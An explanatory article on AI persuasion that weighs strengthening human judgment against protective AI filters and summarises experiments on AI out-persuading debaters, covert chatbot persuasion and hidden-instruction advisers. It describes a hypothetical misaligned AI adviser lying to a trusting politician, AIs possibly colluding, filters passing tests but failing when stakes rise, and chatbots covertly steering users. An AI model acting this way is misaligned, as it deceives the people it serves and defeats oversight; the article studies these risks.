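# Whether strengthening human judgment can keep pace with superhuman AI persuaders

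## Strengthening people's judgment or filtering what reaches them

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to change what people believe or do. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments have reasons to want it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that conversational AI already changes more minds than expert human persuaders do. A superhuman persuader is a system that beats the best human persuaders under the same conditions. People disagree about how to protect the public from one.

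One proposal is to make people better judges of what they hear, and another is to put a protective AI between them and the persuader. Supporters of protective AI argue that human cognition limits what better judgment can achieve, so only a machine can keep up as persuaders improve. Opponents answer that people would have to trust the protective AI too, and that nobody can yet be sure whose interests it would serve.

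### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. A chatbot can persuade someone by citing accurate figures on rents or by inventing them. Researchers mostly use the word this broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because many real conversations mix the two.

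Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in how they judge. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion by the process used. Rational persuasion has open goals, supplies facts and reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation avoids that scrutiny or wears it down. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but coercion is separate because it takes options away. On this account, even a failed attempt at manipulation does a kind of harm, because it doesn't respect the target's own deliberation.

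Applying the distinction is harder. A campaign's chatbot can state only true facts while leaving out every fact that hurts its case, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives this selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line. A popular test for manipulation is whether the influence bypasses the target's reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that this test misses peer pressure and charm, which can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. The test also catches ordinary testimony, which is hardly manipulative even though people often take one another's word without consciously reasoning about it. Any person or machine trying to stop manipulation while letting honest argument through faces this problem.

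### Boosts, nudges and filters

A boost is a measure, such as training or an advance warning, that improves a person's ability to judge and leaves the judging to them. The term comes from behavioural science, where *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) defines boosts as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. The aim of a boost has to be visible to the person, who can accept or decline the boost.

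Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff developed the idea of the boost in contrast to the nudge, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had made popular with governments. A nudge steers people in a predictable direction by changing the setting in which they choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan, which relies on most people doing nothing. A boost with the same goal might teach employees a simple rule for dividing up their savings. To tell the two apart, they suggest removing the measure and seeing what happens. If behaviour reverts, the measure was probably a nudge, but if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost.

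Some boosts are short-term and would not pass that test. A doctor will struggle to work out how likely a patient with certain symptoms is to have sepsis if told that 10% of walk-in patients have it, that 80% of those patients show the symptoms, and that 10% of everyone else shows them too. Restated for 100 patients, the same figures give 8 with sepsis and the symptoms and 9 with the symptoms but no sepsis, so 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis. Presenting the numbers this way is a short-term boost because it helps with one decision, while teaching the doctor to do the conversion is a long-term boost. Warnings are a borderline case. Sunstein classes them as "educative nudges", and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that these largely overlap with short-term boosts.

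*Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) describes several candidate methods for strengthening people's judgment online. Inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them weakened examples of the techniques. Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what other sources say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. Critical ignoring is the skill of choosing what to ignore.

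A filter is an AI system that screens, rewrites, ranks or blocks messages before they influence a person. It does not improve the person's own competence. By the removal test it resembles a nudge, because a user who switches it off is as exposed as before, and perhaps more so after years of relying on it. But a filter that blocks messages goes further than a nudge, which by definition removes no options. A filter can also work without the user noticing, whereas a boost needs the user's attention and cooperation.

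### Who makes the final judgment

These protections differ most usefully in how much of the judging they leave to the person. Take a voter who talks to a chatbot about housing policy for fifteen minutes, and suppose that a campaign against rent control runs the chatbot. From most to least in the voter's hands, the possible protections are:

- Training in advance. A month earlier the voter took a short course in lateral reading. When the chatbot describes a city where rent control supposedly halted all building, the voter opens another tab and looks for independent accounts. No machine helps, and the verdict is the voter's own. A notice on the screen before the chat begins, stating who pays for the chatbot, belongs at this step too.
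- Warning during the conversation. A live monitor, an assistant that watches the exchange and flags manipulation as it happens, points out in the sixth minute that the chatbot has moved from building figures to the voter's fear of losing a home. The voter still sees every message and decides what to make of it.
- Rewriting. A filter strips out the appeal to fear and adds a figure that the chatbot omitted. The voter weighs the argument, but it is an argument that the filter has edited.
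- Blocking. The filter withholds some of the chatbot's messages, or ends the conversation. The voter judges whatever remains and may not know what is missing.
- Deciding for the user. The voter's assistant questions the chatbot itself and reports which housing policy the voter should support. The only thing left for the voter to judge is whether to trust the assistant.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation often works covertly, and that its most dangerous forms change a person's judgment without the person fully realising how or why. The case for a live monitor rests on this covertness, since people may not recall last month's lesson when they need it. But even a monitor takes over a little of the judging, because it selects which lines to flag. A voter who gets used to relaxing when no flag appears has unintentionally handed over part of the decision.

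### The ceiling argument

The ceiling argument holds that fixed human limits cap what boosts can achieve, so that only filters can keep pace. In premises:

1. AI persuasion can go on improving.
2. Human attention, memory, knowledge and reasoning speed are roughly fixed, so boosts reach a limit.
3. Filters improve with the same technology as persuaders.
4. So past some point only filters protect.

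There are good engineering reasons to think AI persuasion can keep improving. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that persuasion is easy to train for, because a developer can hold a short conversation with someone and then ask what that person thinks. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute practice conversations. AI can also give everyone individual attention, which human persuaders have never had time to do. But the essay also argues that people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so there should be few easy ways to do it. The training signal is also flawed, because what people say they believe just after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will do later. A system could get very good at changing questionnaire answers without gaining much lasting influence over anyone.

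However, an AI could be extremely persuasive by earning trust, without any trick that overwhelms the mind. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that the familiar picture of a pushy salesman is wrong. Its example is a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right again and again, and then falsely reports that a longtime human aide is disloyal. Trusting the AI has always served the politician well, and nothing distinguishes this claim from the true ones. The post does not predict that an AI could convince people that 1+1=3, and an AI would not need that ability to persuade people in this way.

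The premise about human limits is hard to deny where it says that memory and reading speed are roughly fixed. It is less clear that boosts therefore run out, because a skill can improve while the capacities beneath it stay the same. Herzog and Hertwig point to evidence that simple rules which ignore most of the available information can match or beat more complex methods. A voter who pauses to look up who runs the chatbot needs no extra memory, and the habit works just as well against a persuader that can deliver huge amounts of text or huge numbers of claims in a short time. Limited attention also constrains the persuader a little, since the voter can read only so much in fifteen minutes.

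But checking other sources helps only if some of them are independent. In the politician's case, a colleague's remark, a think-tank report and many constituents' emails all support the lie, and all trace back in some way to the same AI. Checking one against another would only make the politician more confident in the lie. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes more generally how AI systems that are numerous and fast, and that have seen far more data about their domains than any human, can make the world itself hard for people to understand. Boosts are also unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to take them up, according to Herzog and Hertwig. Boosts therefore probably have a ceiling, but the premise doesn't show how high it is, and the ceiling would do no harm if persuaders never reached it.

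The argument that filters can keep pace is that if a persuader chooses a message because it predicts the message will sway the voter for a bad reason, an equally capable filter can make the same prediction and flag it. This works best against plain falsehoods and threats, and less well when the persuader imitates an ordinary, thoughtful conversation about what is fair to tenants. The filter has access only to the message that arrived, not to the alternatives the persuader drafted and discarded, so a carefully selected series of arguments can look like an honest case that happens to be strong.

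The assumption that the filter and the persuader are equally capable is also a large one. A campaign may rent the best model on the market while the voter's phone runs a cheap one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a prediction that AI will be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. If catching a subtle error about housing economics takes general intelligence, filters could lag behind persuaders in the interval between the two, even though both use the same technology.

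### The trust-transfer reply

The reply grants that a filter might be capable enough and asks why anyone should trust it. It continues the numbering:

5. People cannot check a filter whose reasoning they cannot follow.
6. The filter's alignment is as uncertain as the persuader's.
7. So the filter relocates the risk.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from those its users or developers intend. A misaligned filter could easily do damage because it selects what its user sees.

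People can check such a filter to some extent without understanding how it works, just as they judge many other devices by their results. Testers can give it thousands of messages that they have already classified and count its mistakes. But a filter could behave well on the test and badly when something important is at stake. A good record offers limited reassurance because, as in the example of the politician's AI adviser, it can make a single lie believable. Another difficulty, raised by Christiano, is that people who deploy an AI today often have to understand it quite well, but AI may take over that work too.

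*Risks from AI persuasion* treats the difficulty of training a system to explain correctly, rather than just persuade, as a special case of the alignment problem. Developers who train on customers' approval tend to get systems that tell customers what they want to hear. A filter built that way would presumably let through whatever its user already believed. Adding a second AI does not guarantee a check on the first. The forum post about the politician observes that the second AI would have to want to expose the lie and be able to, and it leaves open the possibility that AIs with different goals would collude. Even without collusion, two systems could fail together because they share a developer, training data or a blind spot.

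The premise is too strong, because an argument that every filter is somewhat doubtful does not show that every filter is as doubtful as the thing it guards against. In the housing example, the chatbot exists to win votes for a campaign. A filter from an unconnected developer that only flags missing figures surely starts from a better position, even if its alignment is far from certain.

Moving the risk from the persuaders to a filter can also reduce it. The voter doesn't choose the many persuaders they meet, but they could choose a single filter, and auditors could then concentrate on it. However, a fault in the filter would affect everything the voter reads, while a dishonest campaign chatbot has the voter's attention for only fifteen minutes.

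### If both sides are right

The two arguments have premises about different things, although they are often presented as rivals. The ceiling argument is about what people and machines can do, while the trust-transfer reply is about whether people can know what a machine is trying to do. Both could be right if boosts reach their limit when nobody can vouch for the only filters strong enough to help. Their conclusions are also compatible, since even if only filters could protect people, existing filters might not. Both arguments could also be wrong, if simple habits hold up better than expected and filters prove easy enough to audit.

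Rules or groups might also protect people without either method. *Risks from AI persuasion* lists bans, disclaimers and limits on building highly persuasive systems separately from personal filters and critical-thinking techniques. A law could ban campaigns from running covert persuaders, or make them liable for the harm. Groups could pool what their members notice, so that when one voter spots a false claim about rent control, many others don't have to spot it themselves. Herzog and Hertwig, the leading advocates of boosts, also want regulation. They see boosts as a first line of response while slower measures catch up, and they warn that industries tend to recast problems they created as failures of individual responsibility.

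If such measures were enough, the "only" in the ceiling argument would be false, and the voter would not need a personal filter. But they are hard to enforce, because a regulator has to recognise covert manipulation to punish it. A regulator that uses an AI to find manipulation faces the same doubts about that AI as the voter would about a personal filter.

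## How AI out-argued champion debaters, and what slowed it down

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), since retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compares how well leading chatbots, laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters persuade people. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, preregistered all four, committing to their methods before collecting any data. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, and lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

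### How the contest worked

In the first three experiments, users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without being told which it was. The conversation could run to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, they rated the position again.

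Some participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. This control group shows how much people's answers drift between two askings of the same question when nobody has argued with them. The persuasive effect is the extra shift, in points, among people who talked with a persuader. The analysis also adjusts for each person's starting position, the issue they discussed and how many of these conversations they had already had.

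The AI debaters were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told each model to lead with facts and evidence because this had worked best in earlier experiments.

They also recruited strong human opponents. For one group, they ran a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other human persuaders argued the same ones. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The top performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

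| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

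AI's effect was about 13 points. The debaters did nearly twice as well as random laypeople, so skill and preparation clearly helped, but they closed less than half of the gap with AI.

Because a group average could hide an exceptional individual, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the lay and debating groups. None of them beat the AI average. The best, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, which was 4 points short. AI also led on all ten issues.

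By the usual definition, this makes AI a superhuman persuader, but only under the conditions tested. The persuaders were strangers to their listeners and communicated only by text. Humans could not paste in prepared passages or start typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them down. Nobody tested experienced salespeople or politicians, or friends whom the listener already trusted. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) counts relationship-building and mass persuasion in the same family of abilities, and judges that AI's lead in the laboratory probably does not extend outside it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) agrees, because an AI that can win a debate still cannot make anyone listen to it.

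### Donations, and what remained months later

People give up nothing by moving a slider on a questionnaire, so the fourth experiment measured whether they would donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

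This answers the suspicion that people were only giving polite answers on a questionnaire. But the stakes were low, and the researchers had only just given people the money, so donating it probably felt like less of a loss than donating from their own bank accounts. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share than people who had talked to a canvasser, and neither conversation still had a detectable effect.

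The effect on attitudes also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the fading is consistent with earlier work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of older models by an overlapping team, found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

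If those figures held in an election, a campaign chatbot would sway many more votes by reaching people the day before the poll than by reaching them the previous winter. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve even when AI is everywhere, and a fall of 85% fits that prediction. But for most issues, the follow-up measured the lasting effect of only one short conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated conversations would just restore the original effect or increase it.

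### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Exposure to superhuman AI has made human players better at board games, so the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

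The debaters learned what to imitate. They wrote longer messages and made about half as many checkable claims again as before. However, their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of half a point to a gain of two and a half. Against the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points and now trailed by 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller because it compares them with AI's average across experiments.)

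A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The AI had higher throughput, the amount of text or number of claims a persuader can deliver in a given time. The researchers then handicapped the AI by making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 51 words.

Models turned out to be bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers reset the target each day:

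target = (51 − p × m) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already finished and m is the model's average length so far. If a model averaged 60 words over the first quarter of its conversations, its target for the rest would be 48, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

These limits eliminated AI's lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. No other change the researchers tried had this effect, and the limits required neither better human judgment nor a second AI. The result doesn't show whether a government could enforce such limits.

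The slowed AI was still about as persuasive as champion debaters after coaching. Its effect was nearly 10 points, 4.2 points less than that of the full-speed AI. But there are few champion debaters, and each can hold only one conversation at a time. Limits on speed and length don't reduce the number of conversations an AI can hold at once.

### Why quantity persuades

The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The researchers think the number of claims is the main reason for the AI's lead. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

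Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI cut their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points each, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. The human persuaders had also tried softer methods. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

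It is less clear how the claims affect a listener. Each one might add a little weight. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take its length as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. The data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, which matter for whether the AI was persuading fairly. Winning by finding the fact someone cares about is roughly what a good teacher does, but winning because nobody can examine 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is closer to manipulation.

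Besides changing the number of claims, the speed limit gave people a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left less opportunity for this, but they point out that opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, and the AI's effect faded no faster than the humans'. If thinking time did explain part of the result, listeners could impose some of the limit themselves by waiting before they answer.

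### What the listeners noticed

Listeners were very poor at telling when the persuader had its facts wrong. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This question may miss some doubts, because a wrong figure does not always feel like a lie. But inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with listeners changing their minds.

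This is strong evidence for the part of the ceiling argument that says human attention and knowledge are limited. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrives about every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to read it and type a reply in that time. No course in checking sources would let anyone look up every claim during the conversation.

To count the errors, the researchers used an automated system that extracted each claim and checked it by searching the web. In the 2025 study, a similar AI fact-checker's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A filter or live monitor could presumably run the same checks during a conversation. It would catch wrong figures but not a misleading selection of correct ones. A monitor looking for emotional tricks would have found less to flag, since the AI in these experiments had instructions to win with information.

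AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue, and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is some evidence that preparation can matter, but being well informed was far from enough to cancel AI's lead. The better-informed listeners already had this knowledge, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. The figures also measure only AI's lead over humans, not the total protection that knowledge provides. Becoming well informed about everything a chatbot might bring up would take a great deal of study.

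The paper's conclusion that training humans "does not appear to close that gap" applies only to persuaders, because the listeners received no training. A debater has to produce arguments and can type only so fast, even with perfect advice, whereas a listener can leave claims unanswered and believe none of them until a better source confirms the important ones. The failed coaching shows that a fixed human capacity can hold back people who train hard. This makes a similar limit on listeners more plausible, but the result does not measure that limit.

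Listeners might be able to change at least one habit that makes them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, which made them easier to persuade. Many saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI has no real opinion to change. To argue back, they would only have to believe that it does some good even when the other side will never give in. The experiments did not try to teach anyone this, and exercise is a less contentious subject than immigration. But they suggest that people do not always use their ability to resist persuasion.

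### Bigger models and better training

The other half of the ceiling argument is that the persuaders will keep improving. In the largest study of what makes AI more persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 older models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions.

Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. On average, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. With the leading models of the time at about 10.6 points, the fitted line is:

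predicted effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

where k is how many times more computing power the new model uses. A hundredfold increase adds about 3.2 points. To reach 20 points by size alone, a developer would need roughly 800,000 times the computing power. Nobody should trust the line that far out, but it shows how slowly size pays off.

The work developers do after the initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older and much larger version of GPT-4o. People can run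 a model of that size on a laptop, so persuasive AI isn't limited to the companies with the largest models.

The same method added only 0.6 points on average to models that large developers had already refined. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added about half a point. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive.

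More persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. A model explicitly told to use fabricated information became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. This is mildly good news, because a fact-checking filter might remove the errors without removing the honest part of the case, but it would leave most of the persuasion in place.

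AI debaters appear to have improved. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51% of its debates against 20 experienced human debaters, while the models in the 2026 contest were well ahead of champions. The comparison is rough, because judges scored the earlier debates and nobody measured whether an audience changed its mind.

Developers also have training methods that the 2025 study did not try. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes one that rewards a model both for how the listener's beliefs change during the conversation and for the final result. Models trained this way learned to find out why a listener was resistant before arguing, and they easily beat models that had only received instructions. However, other AI models simulated the listeners, and tactics that work on them may not work on real people. The method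 lets a model practice without human listeners, which removes one obstacle to improvement, but a developer still needs real people to find out whether the practice helped.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling of its own

In 2024 it looked as though AI persuasion might soon level off. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared single written messages by models of different sizes. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The estimated limit was about 12 points, though models trained specifically to persuade might go higher.

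In the 2025 experiments, researchers let people talk to the models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from it, and the best combination of model, training and instructions reached an estimated 15.9 points. The 2024 limit applied to written messages, and persuaders can use other formats. Speech and video are the obvious ones to try next, although earlier research on political messages found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

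Reading time is a harder limit to overcome. In a typical six-turn conversation, the full-speed AI wrote about 1,800 words, which the listener had to read and answer in 14 minutes. A listener might manage somewhat more in that time, but not ten times more. If AI's lead comes from the quantity of information it delivers, that lead cannot grow much further. A better model could still choose its 37 claims more cleverly, though the small benefit from personalisation so far is weak evidence that this wouldn't help much.

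Facts may also limit persuasion. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that persuasion which needs evidence can go only as far as what someone can reasonably claim about reality. This limit seems weak in a 14-minute chat, since listeners hardly noticed false claims. It would be stronger where people have the time and a reason to check.

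Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also mention communication theories that say people are hard to persuade beyond a certain point. Their highest estimate is consistent with these theories. The newer models of 2026 averaged about 13 points, which is not obviously more than the best 2025 set-up could achieve. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different issues and control groups, but the trend looks more like slow growth than rapid growth.

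This matters because the ceiling argument depends on persuaders continuing to improve after people have stopped. If attention limits both, training would only have to prepare people for AI moderately better than today's, which is easier than preparing them for AI that improves forever. That could still be too hard, since untrained listeners already do badly against current AI.

All these limits apply to a short conversation with a stranger. The politician's trusted AI adviser needs only one false sentence to mislead the politician, who wouldn't have to spend any extra time reading. A 14-minute experiment cannot measure how persuasive that sentence would be.

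## Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion over a longer period and in a more natural setting. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was doing so.
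- The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The open group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

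The 21 points describe how many people chose each answer, while the 13 points by which AI moved people in the contest with expert persuaders describe how far the average rating moved, so the two figures are not comparable. If ratings from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points. The open conversation was therefore probably about as persuasive as conversations in other experiments, and the covert chatbot's weak result was not a sign that AI persuasion had stopped working.

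Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

Perhaps the policy rarely came up. In simplified form:

average effect = share of people who encounter the argument × effect on each of them

If one participant in ten raised the policy, and the chatbot moved each of them by 0.34 standard deviations, the average effect across all participants would be 0.034. The average would be the same if everyone raised the policy and the chatbot moved each person by only 0.034. In the first case, covert persuasion is nearly as strong as open persuasion, and people are safe only because it has few opportunities. In the second, covert persuasion is weak even when it has the opportunity.

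Hiding the aim also limits what a chatbot can write. An open persuader can spend a whole conversation on one policy and supply dozens of facts, but a covert one would give itself away by doing so. Similarly, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side changed people's positions, while models that answered with their ordinary political lean had no detectable effect.

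Openness itself probably doesn't explain the gap. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Removing the AI's instruction to persuade didn't either, as long as it still supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was much smaller only when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument.

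The open conversation's effect may have been larger partly because the conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. But timing can't be the whole explanation. If the effect faded as quickly as those of the GPT-4o conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a month, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, still four times the covert effect.

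### Bad advice that people asked for

Covert persuasion can work much better when someone has asked for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people asked AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option.

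The hidden instruction raised preference for the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people who consulted these advisers still called them helpful.

Everyone who consulted an adviser with a hidden instruction encountered the biased advice, because it concerned the decision they were making. They also had less reason to resist it, since few people feel as strongly about fitness trackers as they do about economic policy. The participants only rated their options, and they might have been more careful with their own money. But companies have a clear motive to try this on real customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that the incentive to build commercial influence into chatbots grows as people use them to find things online.

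### Superhuman in experiments, ordinary elsewhere

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI is currently between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. A professional here means someone doing their own job, such as a salesperson making sales. The two higher levels on Linch's scale are the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy, and systems that are meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

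Linch bases the estimate less on experiments than on how little effect AI persuasion seems to have in the world. The estimate is a judgement with moderate uncertainty, and its weakness is that a lack of visible effects could mean either that AI is a mediocre persuader or that few people have used it well.

Tadepalli is more confident that success in experiments has not carried over to real campaigns. People in an experiment have agreed to a long conversation, while a campaign first has to get voters' attention. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign used a chatbot to text voters and reported that 1.7% replied. Between 10 and 20% of those who replied (about two or three of every thousand voters contacted) stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, the average shift across all voters contacted would have been only 0.2 points.

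Even so, a chatbot could be worth paying for. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and include the cost of reaching people in their estimates. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) gives their result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. However, Chen and colleagues found traditional methods easier to scale. Simon also thinks that attention is harder to get than agreement, and that people who already hold a view are even harder to move.

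Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But many things affect an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An advertisement also cannot answer objections the way a chatbot can.

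Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. But these were the ones OpenAI had caught, and a successful operation might be harder to find.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion there, invite strangers to challenge it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind.

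*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, explains the method. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best, and an account posted it, usually about 15 minutes later. In one group, the models saw only the post. In a second, they also had the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's earlier activity. The third group used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.

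| Source of the comment | Comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The personalised AI ranked at the 99th percentile of active users and the 98th percentile of experts, defined as active users who had already won at least 30 deltas. Personal details did little to make the AI more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues also found in later experiments. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far less capable than today's models.

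These percentiles compare the AI with people commenting in their spare time, who probably did not write 16 drafts. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left only 478 of 1,061. A user gives up nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Linch notes that OpenAI paid raters to compare GPT-4o's arguments with human ones from the same forum, and the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

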